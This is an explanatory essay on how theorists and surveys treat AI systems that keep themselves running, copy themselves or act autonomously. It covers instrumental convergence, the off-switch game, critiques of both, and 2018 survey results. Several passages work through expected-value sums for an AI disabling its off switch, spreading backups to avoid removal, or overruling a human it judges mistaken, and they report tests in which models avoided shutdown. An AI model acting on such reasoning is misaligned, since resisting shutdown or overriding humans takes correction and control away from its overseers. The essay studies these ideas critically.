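# What people believe about AI systems that persist, copy themselves and act on their own, and how those beliefs are measured

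## What does it mean to say that an AI keeps itself going or acts on its own?

Psychologists, pollsters and researchers in human–computer interaction study public beliefs about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, whether they have anything like a mind, and how people should treat or restrain them. Some of this research concerns behaviour that most people associate more with living things than with software. An AI system might act to stay in operation, make copies of itself, or work for long stretches without a person telling it what to do. Films tend to combine these behaviours in a single machine, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* series, which attacks humanity in order to survive. Surveys have asked the public fairly often about AI acting alone, rarely about AI seeking to stay in operation, and hardly at all about AI copying itself.

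These terms are hard to use clearly in a survey. Engineers and philosophers mean different things by "autonomous", and "self-preservation" suggests a fear of death that a machine need not have. A person who agrees that an AI "acts on its own" could be agreeing to any of several claims, some of which are also true of simple devices such as a thermostat.

### Staying in operation

Self-continuation means an AI system acting in ways that keep it running, whatever the cause. Vuong, La and colleagues (2023) call this self-prolongation in *How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind*, and give the simple example of a robot that charges its own batteries without human help. The robot doesn't have to mind running out of power, because an engineer can write a rule that sends it to the charger when the battery is low.

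More sophisticated systems might keep themselves running because of what they pursue, and here there are two possibilities. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, writes them down as two formulas. One kind of agent has its own continued existence as its objective. It follows the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right],$$

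where the bracketed term equals 1 at every time step at which the agent is still running and 0 otherwise, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The other kind of agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward it earns at step $t$ for doing its task. Survival appears nowhere in this second formula. But an agent that someone has switched off usually earns nothing, so staying on tends to raise the total anyway. Theorists call the general version of this thought instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, staying in operation among them.

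Altman argues that an observer often cannot tell the two agents apart. If a task gives one unit of reward for every step in operation, both agents maximise the same sum. Separating them takes a specially designed choice, such as whether to accept a job that gives more reward than the agent could collect by continuing to run, but ends in shutdown. The reward-maximiser takes the job, while the agent whose objective is existence turns it down if that lets it run longer.

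Researchers have run tests in which AI models took steps to avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that such results do not demonstrate a survival drive like an animal's, since the behaviour can be a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit. That seems right, but if behaviour alone cannot show that a system values its own existence, it cannot rule this out either.

### Making copies

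Self-replication means an AI system making working copies of itself. Safety researchers often use a stricter definition. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent self-replicates when it puts a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), the application code and the software environment they run in. Because the copying must happen without supervision, this definition requires a kind of autonomy. An AI that copies itself only when an engineer approves each copy meets the broad definition but not the stricter one.

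"Autonomous replication" covers even more abilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the phrase for a system that makes money to fund its operations, acquires computing resources, installs and maintains copies of itself, and adapts to obstacles such as security measures. Someone alarmed by autonomous replication may be worried about the system making money or getting around security measures, but indifferent to it copying itself.

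Copying could sometimes be a way for an AI system to keep itself going. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test in which an automated process periodically scales down running services to free up resources, and a system with copies elsewhere would be harder to remove. But suppose a program copies itself to a second machine and somebody then deletes the original. The program has kept itself running only if the copy counts as the same program, and none of these definitions settles whether it does.

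### Two meanings of autonomy

Operational autonomy means carrying out tasks without a human directing or approving each step. An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. They describe five levels, each named for the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the higher levels the user is, in ascending order, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and an observer. The same agent with the same tools could run at any of these levels. If a user asks about the economic impact of generative AI, the agent might suggest search terms while the user does the research,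 or it might draft the research plan itself and ask the user for comments.

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. This agent has high autonomy, more than a much more powerful agent that stops to ask its user for feedback. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from capability, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

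Some writers call a machine autonomous only if it does more than run without a human. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs unattended, but it would be strange to call it autonomous. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, therefore reserve the word for machines whose actions depend on conditions they meet while running. On this account, a garden-watering system that measures soil moisture is more autonomous than one that runs on a timer, because the owner does not have to step in after heavy rain.

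Self-government is the stronger sense of autonomy, in which an agent chooses and changes its own goals. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, traces it to Kant's idea of giving oneself the law. A self-driving car has operational autonomy but not self-government, because it decides how to act in traffic without human intervention, but someone else chose its purpose of driving safely from one place to another. Whether any AI could have self-government is disputed. Totschnig opposes the view that an agent could not rationally change its final goal because the change would frustrate the goal it already has.

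Official definitions do not help much, because they seem to use "autonomy" in different senses. The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) adopts the strong sense, defining an autonomous system as one that can change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. It calls a system "automated" if it only functions without human intervention under specified conditions. The background calculator that Feng and colleagues rate as highly autonomous would therefore not count as autonomous under this standard. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, refers to systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy", which fits the weaker sense better.

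*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that writers have confused both technical and public discussion by neglecting such differences of degree. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that when non-experts hear that a machine has autonomy, they imagine it has free will and interests of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio offer no survey evidence for this claim.

### Four plain cases

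Simple machines are a good test of these definitions, because hardly anyone thinks that simple machines want anything.

| Case | Keeps itself running | Copies itself | Works without step-by-step human direction | Changes its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server program that restarts after a crash | Yes | No | Only in restarting | No |
| Computer worm held only in memory | No | Yes | Yes | No |
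| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent that picks new goals but needs approval to act | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a server program carries out only the commands an administrator types, but includes a small routine that restarts it whenever it crashes. The program keeps itself going, though restarting is the only thing it does unattended. If the routine belongs to the operating system instead, then strictly speaking something else keeps the program going. The same distinction applies to AI, since a company's ordinary cloud software may restart a model that has done nothing to cause the restart.

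A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Some worms exist only in a computer's working memory and do nothing to prevent a reboot from erasing them, so they copy themselves without protecting themselves. Worms act without a human, but an AI that waits for an engineer to approve each copy can copy itself without operational autonomy. A thermostat turns the heating on and off all winter with nobody watching, but it neither protects nor copies itself, and a person chooses the temperature.

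An agent that changes its own goal but has no other kind of autonomy is harder to find. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional AI called Corion in a series of vignette experiments, in which people read randomly assigned descriptions and then answer the same questions. In one description, Corion gives up its goal of doing maths calculations and decides to read about the properties of wind and heat instead, which is self-government. But the same description has Corion turning itself on at will and acting completely independently of others, which adds operational autonomy and something close to self-continuation. Readers could be reacting to any of these. The pure case in the table is an agent that settles on a new goal by itself, then waits for a person to approve every action and switches off on schedule. Such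 an agent would be an odd product, but it is logically possible.

### Four kinds of question

Even with the behaviour pinned down, a survey can ask different things about it.

- Does present AI do this? Shank and Gott (2019), in *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, had people describe a real encounter with an AI and then rate a statement about it: "[AI] seeks continued functioning."
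- Will future AI do this? An invented example would be "One day, robots will copy themselves without human help."
- Would it be dangerous? Pauketat and colleagues used the statement "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people."
- Should it be allowed? *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022) asked about a list of possible rights, which suggests a sentence such as "Robots should have the right to copy and duplicate."

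A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Someone might think that no existing AI tries to stay on, expect that some will, regard this as useful in a space probe, and still want it banned from the home. In the first Corion experiment, reading about an autonomous assistant made people rate AI as more harmful but had no detectable effect on their support for bans.

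Answers are hard to interpret when one question covers two of these at once. "How concerned are you about AI acting on its own?" combines likelihood and severity. Someone who thinks it would be catastrophic but is nearly impossible may choose "somewhat concerned", and so may someone who thinks it is certain but mild. Answers to permission questions can also depend on a forecast. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* found that willingness to grant rights depended on the capacities people believed robots have or will have, so two people who disagree about a right may actually disagree about what robots will be like.

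### Seeing a mind in a machine

Many of these studies also measure mind perception, a person's judgement of which mental capacities another being has. Mind perception is a fact about the person judging, who may be wrong about the other being.

The standard account comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They collected 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including an infant, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked respondents to compare all 78 possible pairs of characters on either one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character they liked more. The researchers then analysed the capacity ratings using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings.

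The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities, and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8 per cent. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience. The more agency a character seemed to have, the more respondents thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death. Their reluctance to harm a character was much more closely related to its perceived experience than to its perceived agency.

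Later studies disagree about the number of dimensions. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) found three, named body, heart and mind, while *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found only one. The result seems to depend partly on which beings and capacities researchers include and how they ask the questions.

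Agency in this sense differs from autonomy, since a person can believe that a chess program plans and thinks while knowing that it moves only when told to. The 18 capacities also do not include self-continuation. Shank and Gott treated it as a possible sign of mind by including "seeks continued functioning" among their 16 measures of mind perception, next to statements such as "has desires", though the restarting server is a reason to be cautious about that.

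### Items, ratings and scales

An item is a single question or statement in a questionnaire. Respondents often answer with an agreement rating, a number showing how much they agree with the statement. In the data that Vuong and colleagues analysed, ratings ran from 1 ("completely disagree") to 5 ("completely agree"). Other researchers offer seven options, as *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* did for statements about a robot called George, such as "George can experience fear".

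A scale is a set of items whose answers researchers combine into one score, usually by averaging. People also call the row of answer options a scale. Pauketat and colleagues measured perceived harm with three items, each rated from 1 to 7. A respondent who answers 6, 5 and 4 and one who answers 7, 7 and 1 both score 5, though they hold different opinions.

Researchers average answers to several items because people can easily misread a single item, and because several items about different sides of one attitude should give a steadier result. They need separate tests to check how steady a score is and whether it reflects the attitude they meant to measure. A scale's name is a poor guide to its content. The scale that Pauketat and colleagues call AI Caution averages three items about bans, including one on AI-enhanced humans and one on the development of sentience, the capacity to have good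 or bad experiences. A high score shows support for banning certain kinds of advanced AI, but it doesn't show what someone thinks of machines that keep themselves running.

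## Why might an AI persist, copy itself or act independently, according to theory?

Theorists explain self-continuation in two different ways. Decision theorists and AI safety researchers argue that staying in operation helps with almost any task, so a system could protect itself without caring about its own existence. A tradition that began in biology treats self-maintenance as a mark of life, and possibly as the beginning of a mind. Someone who sees fear in a robot that guards its power supply is closer to the biological tradition.

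### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early version of the first of these explanations in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He describes a robot built only to play chess, and argues that unless its designers are very careful, it will resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and make copies of itself. Omohundro thinks nobody has to program these behaviours, because they follow from pursuing a goal competently.

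The argument starts by defining an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks or a theorem prover. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, draws on economics with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up anywhere better. An agent that avoids such losses behaves as if it maximises expected utility, which means giving each possible outcome a number, weighting the numbers by their probabilities, and picking the action with the highest total. If a robot scores outcomes only by games of chess played, a future in which someone has unplugged it scores very low, so preventing that scores better.

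The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake), so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help such a machine achieve a wide range of final goals, so we can make some predictions about it without knowing its final goal. Bostrom lists five of these things: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

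For staying in existence, the argument needs these premises:

1. The system has a goal and chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve it.
2. At least part of the goal lies in the future.
3. The system will achieve more of the goal if it is still running than if someone has switched it off.
4. The system can foresee a switch-off and do something about it.
5. Nothing else in the system's goals outweighs the benefit of staying on.

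If all five premises are true, the system will act to stay on. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals, so the premise about foresight is more likely to be true as systems improve. Omohundro allows for competing goals by defining a "drive" as a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

### A sum with no fear of death in it

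Suppose an AI system has a single task, which is worth 10 if the system finishes it and 0 if it does not. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the system off first. If the system leaves the switch alone, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9.$$

If it can remove the risk at no cost, the expected value is 10. A system that maximises expected value therefore removes the risk.

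The calculation doesn't depend on whether the machine is alive or feels anything. Bostrom therefore holds that an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have reason to survive in order to achieve its other goals. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that people feel and sometimes resist. For example, most people have good reasons to file a tax return, whatever their other goals, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

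However, if the chance of a switch-off is $p$ and the task is worth $V$, removing the risk gains at most $pV$. Here $pV$ is 1, so small changes to the story can cancel the gain and overturn the result.

| Version of the example | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 10 |
| Disabling takes effort worth 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Tampering has a 20% chance of causing an immediate shutdown | 9 | 8 |
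| The designers' goal deducts 5 for tampering | 9 | 5 |
| A replacement is certain to finish the task | 10 | 10 |
| The system has already finished the task | 10 | 10 |

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case of the replacement row. If two AIs have the same goal, the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the more capable one to pursue that goal.

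The argument also fails if the system never takes the off switch into account. An ordinary chess program searches only through legal chess moves, which don't include stopping someone from turning it off. The argument applies only to a system that has some model of people and power supplies and can take actions that affect them. It also doesn't apply to a system that follows fixed rules without weighing consequences.

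Designers might try to exploit these exceptions, for example by giving the system a goal that expires after a set time. Omohundro warns that a system with a carelessly written time limit could build helpers that don't have one.

### From staying on to copying

Copying is another way to reduce the risk of interruption. Suppose the system in the example makes a backup that can finish the task alone and has its own independent 10 per cent chance of being switched off. The task now fails only if both are switched off, which has a 1 per cent chance, so the expected value rises from 9 to 9.9. A second such backup raises it to 9.99. If making and running each copy reduces the expected value by 0.5, only the first backup is worth making.

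These figures assume that the shutdowns are independent. If one administrator can turn off every machine in the building, the backup adds nothing and the value stays at 9. This is why Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects systems to spread their copies across different places. Omohundro also mentions a motive for copying unrelated to safety, that several copies might achieve more together than one. If every copy could earn a further 10 by doing its own task, the system would have reason to keep copying itself as long as it could find machines and tasks.

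An AI with copies has less reason to protect any one of them. Once a backup exists, disabling the original's switch raises the expected value only from 9.9 to 10, a tenth of the gain without a backup. Omohundro thinks that copies would usually still try to preserve themselves, because each would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Bostrom doubts that survival in the ordinary sense would matter much to software that can easily switch bodies or duplicate itself exactly, and suggests that the continuity of such agents' goals might be a key part of their survival.

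Suppose a program copies itself to a second machine before somebody deletes the original. If the program cares only about its task, it has reason to want something competent to continue the task, and it could readily accept its own deletion if it trusted the copy. Whether the copy counts as the same program makes no difference to the expected-value calculation.

### Acting without asking

Operational autonomy is simpler to explain, because people want it. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that AI systems able to carry out complex plans autonomously have potentially enormous economic value because they can substitute for human labour. For example, a company that removes an approval step to speed up work makes its AI more autonomous without the AI doing anything to cause it.

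Instrumental convergence could also give the AI itself a reason to act independently. A supervisor who approves each step might refuse one, and a refusal, like a switch-off, could keep the system from reaching its goal. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list greater freedom of action, continued operation and additional resources as things that could become useful to a system without being among its final goals. They add that whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints, and that it requires neither consciousness nor hostility.

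The theory predicts roughly the opposite for self-government, the stronger sense of autonomy. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. Omohundro's chess robot would resist a programmer who tried to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. There are exceptions, since a very poor system might accept payment for taking on a marketer's goals, and an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. But the typical agent in this literature could disobey every human instruction while remaining fully committed to a goal that a human gave it.

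Some philosophers reject this part of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal, so dropping it does not mean neglecting the means to any goal the agent has. If this is right, a rational agent could change its final goals, as Totschnig also holds, and predictions based on its present goals would be less reliable.

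### The off-switch game

The system in the expected-value example is certain that finishing its task is good. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017) model a robot that is unsure whether its human wants the action it is considering. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, but the robot does not. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

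This holds for any probabilities, provided that the human knows the value of the action and chooses accordingly. If $U$ is that value, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the value the robot expects from deferring to the human, who allows good actions and blocks bad ones, making the bad ones worth zero. The right side is the value it expects from the better of acting and switching itself off. The two sides are equal when the robot already knows whether the action is good or bad, because it then learns nothing from the human and gains nothing from keeping the switch working.

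Deferring is worth less if the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth $6 - 14e$, which is still better than switching off as long as $e$ is below about 43 per cent. But suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is then worth 8.5 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 10.5e$, so the robot should overrule a human who is wrong more than about one time in ten. That threshold falls further as the robot becomes more confident.

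The game shows that the switch-off argument holds for some systems and not others, depending on what the system is trying to achieve and how sure it is about that goal. A robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if its goal is to do what a person wants and it treats the person's hand on the switch as information about what they want. The chess robot has no such reason. But a robot like this is harder to build than to describe, and one that is confidently wrong about what people want would behave much like the chess robot.

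### Does the thesis support what people draw from it?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that certain things would be useful to have with the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Predicting behaviour requires the second claim. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take a lot of time and might well fail.

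To test that claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires come from a random draw. Every way the world could turn out, including everything Sia does in it, gets a score for how much Sia likes it. No outcome is favoured in advance, and the score for one says nothing about the score for another. Sia then chooses the act $A$ with the highest expected utility,

$$\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W),$$

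where $D(W)$ is the score for outcome $W$ and $P_A(W)$ is the probability of that outcome if Sia does $A$. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision Sia is exactly as likely to prefer $A$ to $B$ as $B$ to $A$. If the only options are to stay on or shut down, and nothing follows from the choice but its immediate results, the odds of staying on are even.

Some biases do appear when Sia has more options or makes several choices in a row. For example, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while that of a predictable act can be very high or very low. Predictable acts are therefore more likely to score highest, and also more likely to score lowest. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each were about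 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, Sia might play a game in which it sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires are random, the first prize is Sia's favourite only one time in ten, so Sia will usually wait.

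Gallow points out that having more choices is not the same as surviving, although the bias towards further choices seems to support the convergence thesis because a machine that is switched off makes no more choices. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing Sia but offers a survivor the same choice again. The bias towards further choices makes Sia more likely to pull the trigger. The biases can also conflict. Answering a reader of a draft, Gallow noted that power-seeking plans often leave more choices open but also leave more to chance, and had no idea which effect would be stronger. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some grains of truth but is mostly false.

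How much this weakens the case for self-continuation depends on whether random desires are a fair model of an AI's goals. Gallow uses them because the orthogonality thesis seems to support this choice, but grants that training a system for a task might well make it want to do that task. Random desires include many that no developer would aim for, such as a strong preference for worlds in which Sia switches itself off on a Tuesday. Developers usually train systems to complete tasks, and most tasks take time. The objection therefore seems strong against Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives an AI reason to keep running, but weaker against the modest claim that a system with a long task has some reason to do so.

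Using decision trees and randomly generated preferences over final outcomes, Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and treats self-preservation as one way of keeping power. But the result may not predict much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing the agent's goal. For example, whether a large sum of money or a scientific discovery gives an agent more power might depend on what it is trying to do. Tarsney expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

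Theorists disagree partly about how far an agent would go. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would help with many goals but points out that most people don't rob banks to get it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. Predictions of catastrophe depend on agents pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A system that prefers to stay on might do nothing worse than finish its work faster when asked to shut down soon.

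Thorstad argues that language models already understand competing values well enough to avoid some of the cruder failures. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research. The model refused on moral grounds. This is rather weak evidence, because a model may answer a hypothetical question one way and act differently when it has a task and the tools to carry it out.

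Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still cite instrumental convergence as one reason to expect AI systems to seek power and self-preservation, in a reply to critics who are more hopeful about aligning AI with human values. But Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that either making the goal more likely to be achieved or fitting with it is an adequate account.

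In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models sometimes acted to keep themselves running when a shutdown would conflict with their task or goal. Other models, or the same models under different instructions, let the shutdown happen. These results roughly match the conditional version of the theory, but they don't show that the models reason the way the theory describes.

### Self-maintenance as a mark of life

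In all of these arguments, survival matters because it serves a goal. The biological tradition starts with survival instead. An organism has to keep itself alive, and things are good or bad for it because of that.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making", in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and separates itself from its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell. Its chemical reactions make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps those reactions together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars while other companies make its machines.

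By this standard, today's AI systems do not make themselves. A server program that restarts after a crash keeps a process going, but it does not make its own chips or electricity. Copying itself would not make it self-producing either. Maturana and Varela regarded reproduction as secondary, because a self-producing unit has to exist before it can reproduce. A mule is alive although it is usually infertile, and a computer worm gets no closer to being an organism by copying itself.

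*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) also claims that living is itself a process of cognition. Taken literally, this means that bacteria have a kind of cognition, which many cognitive scientists reject. Later writers in the tradition developed the idea into an account of why anything matters to a creature. Sugar, for example, matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. On this view, nothing can go well or badly for a system that has no continuing need to maintain itself, even if it plays chess very well.

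*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes a related idea, building robots that regulate themselves as living things do. Organisms survive through homeostasis, which keeps internal conditions such as temperature within safe limits. A robot with a soft, vulnerable body full of sensors would register damage to itself and have to keep its own condition within a workable range. It would then judge its actions partly by their effects on its body. Man and Damasio argue that this could give a machine its own source of motivation and something akin to feeling.

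The robot Man and Damasio propose would break down if it regulated itself badly, whereas a thermostat is unaffected if the room gets cold. But needing to regulate its own condition is not enough to show that the robot feels anything. An engineer could build a robot that reports damage, avoids it and ranks its plans accordingly, and a sceptic could still deny that damage hurts it. Man and Damasio's proposal makes feeling more plausible than it would be in a machine that does not have to maintain its own body, but it provides no way to check whether the feeling is there.

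### From self-preservation to moral consideration

If self-maintenance gives a being interests, it might also give other people duties towards it. A paper published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2023 makes self-preservation the test of whether a robot deserves moral consideration, meaning that people should treat its interests as mattering for their own sake. The reasoning that would support such a test goes as follows:

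1. A being that acts to preserve itself treats its own continuation as something worth having.
2. If a being's continuation is worth having for that being, then events can be good or bad for it, and it has interests.
3. Any being with interests of its own deserves some moral consideration.
4. So a robot that acts to preserve itself deserves some moral consideration.

A test like this would be convenient because nobody knows how to find out whether a machine is conscious, but anyone can watch what it does when someone tries to switch it off. The test also doesn't require a robot to resemble a human in looks or intelligence.

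The expected-value example seems to be a counterexample to the opening premise. The system in that example disables its switch because doing so raises an expected value from 9 to 10, and it would let itself be deleted if a replacement could do the job equally well. Continuing to run helps it do the task, but that doesn't mean continuing is worth anything to the system itself. If self-preserving behaviour were enough to give a system moral claims, an engineer could give them to a vacuum cleaner by adding a few lines of code that send it to its charger.

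A defender could reply that only beings that value their existence for its own sake should pass. This rules out the vacuum cleaner but makes the test much less convenient, because an agent that values survival only as a means can often behave exactly the same way. The defender could instead require a body that has to maintain itself, as Maturana and Varela or Man and Damasio might prefer, but bacteria and grass would then pass more easily than any chatbot. Some environmental philosophers would accept this because they hold that all living things deserve moral consideration, but people who think it depends on the capacity to suffer would not.

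The test also seems to exclude beings that it should include. Someone might one day build a machine that can feel pain but doesn't care whether it continues to exist, and hurting it would presumably still be wrong. Similarly, a dying patient who refuses further treatment has stopped trying to survive, but doctors still have a duty to relieve the patient's pain.

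## Do people think AI seeks to continue functioning, and do they read this as a sign of a mind?

Some philosophers think that a machine that tries to preserve itself might have interests of its own. Hardly anyone has asked whether ordinary people reason in a similar way. The most direct evidence comes from two American surveys in 2018, which asked people to rate an AI they had encountered. On average, they were close to neutral on whether the AI "seeks continued functioning", but they tended to deny that it had desires or a mind of its own. A later analysis of the same answers found that people who agreed more that the AI sought to continue functioning also agreed more that it had a mind, but it is much less clear that the first belief leads to the second.

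### Two surveys about real encounters

In April and July 2018, Shank and Gott surveyed people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They accepted only workers with a good record on earlier tasks. Their advertisement described the topic, so the surveys probably attracted people who already had a story to tell about AI.

Each survey offered four prompts, and respondents chose which one to answer. The April prompts were mostly about thinking and acting. Twenty people described an AI that seemed to plan or make sophisticated decisions, 30 described one that seemed to act on its memory, 46 described one that controlled resources, information or an outcome, and 63 described one that did something surprising. The July prompts were about feeling and resemblance to humans. Fourteen people described an AI that seemed to feel pain, pleasure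 or distress, 21 described one that seemed to express its own desires or beliefs, 22 described one with human-like physical features, and 50 described one that somebody had mistaken for a human.

Respondents saw a broad definition of AI, which covered any computer, app, machine or robot that behaves in ways people would call intelligent in a human, or that learns from new information. The encounter they described could have happened to a friend or relative. One coder counted 76 types of AI in the answers and later sorted them into eight categories, including game AIs, smart assistants and customer service systems.

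Three student coders then scored each answer from 0 to 5 on whether it involved an AI, whether it described a personal interaction and whether it fitted the survey's prompts. If a coder gave an answer any score of 0 or 1, they recommended leaving it out. The coders agreed on 83.9 per cent of the answers, and two more members of the team helped settle the rest. This left 159 of the 183 answers from the April survey and 107 of the 127 from the July survey.

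These are sensible ways to collect vivid examples, which was the aim. The resulting averages describe people who remembered a machine that seemed to have some part of a mind and wrote about it clearly enough to satisfy the coders, so they are not estimates of what the American public believed in 2018.

After describing the encounter, respondents answered questions about whether anything immoral had happened in it. They then rated their agreement with 16 statements about the AI's mind on a scale from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). The averages were as follows.

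| Statement about the AI | April survey | July survey |
|---|---|---|
| can plan actions | 3.29 | 3.42 |
| can act in order to meet its goals | 3.21 | 3.62 |
| can remember the past | 3.18 | 3.11 |
| **seeks continued functioning** | **2.94** | **3.29** |
| can reason | 2.65 | 3.04 |
| has intentions | 2.48 | 2.97 |
| **has a mind of its own** | **2.26** | **2.53** |
| has a personality | 2.15 | 3.25 |
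| can have experiences | 2.02 | 2.55 |
| can feel anticipation | 1.92 | 2.33 |
| can recognise emotion | 1.90 | 2.68 |
| can recognise sensations | 1.78 | 2.24 |
| has beliefs | 1.70 | 2.30 |
| **has desires** | **1.68** | **2.29** |
| can feel distress | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| can experience emotional pain or pleasure | 1.48 | 1.92 |

The statement about continued functioning ranked fourth of the 16 in April and third in July. Its April average was 2.94, close to the neutral midpoint of 3, but most respondents were not neutral. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers lie from their average, was 1.49, the largest for any of the 16 statements. It would have been 1.41 if answers had been spread evenly over the five options, so many respondents must have agreed or disagreed strongly.

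### What could "seeks" mean?

On average, respondents rated "seeks continued functioning" 1.26 points higher than "has desires" in April and 1.00 point higher in July, although in everyday English seeking something usually means wanting it. Two ratings on this scale can differ by at most 4 points, so at least 31 per cent of the April respondents and about a quarter of the July respondents must have rated seeking higher. Unless these people answered carelessly, they thought an AI could seek to keep functioning to a greater degree than it could desire anything.

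They may have been describing behaviour. A phone dims its screen and warns its owner when the battery is low, which helps it stay on. Vuong and colleagues give similar examples of instructions that AI systems follow to protect their own functioning, such as blocking viruses or warning of overheating. Someone thinking of these examples could agree with the statement in the same way they might say that a thermostat seeks 20 degrees.

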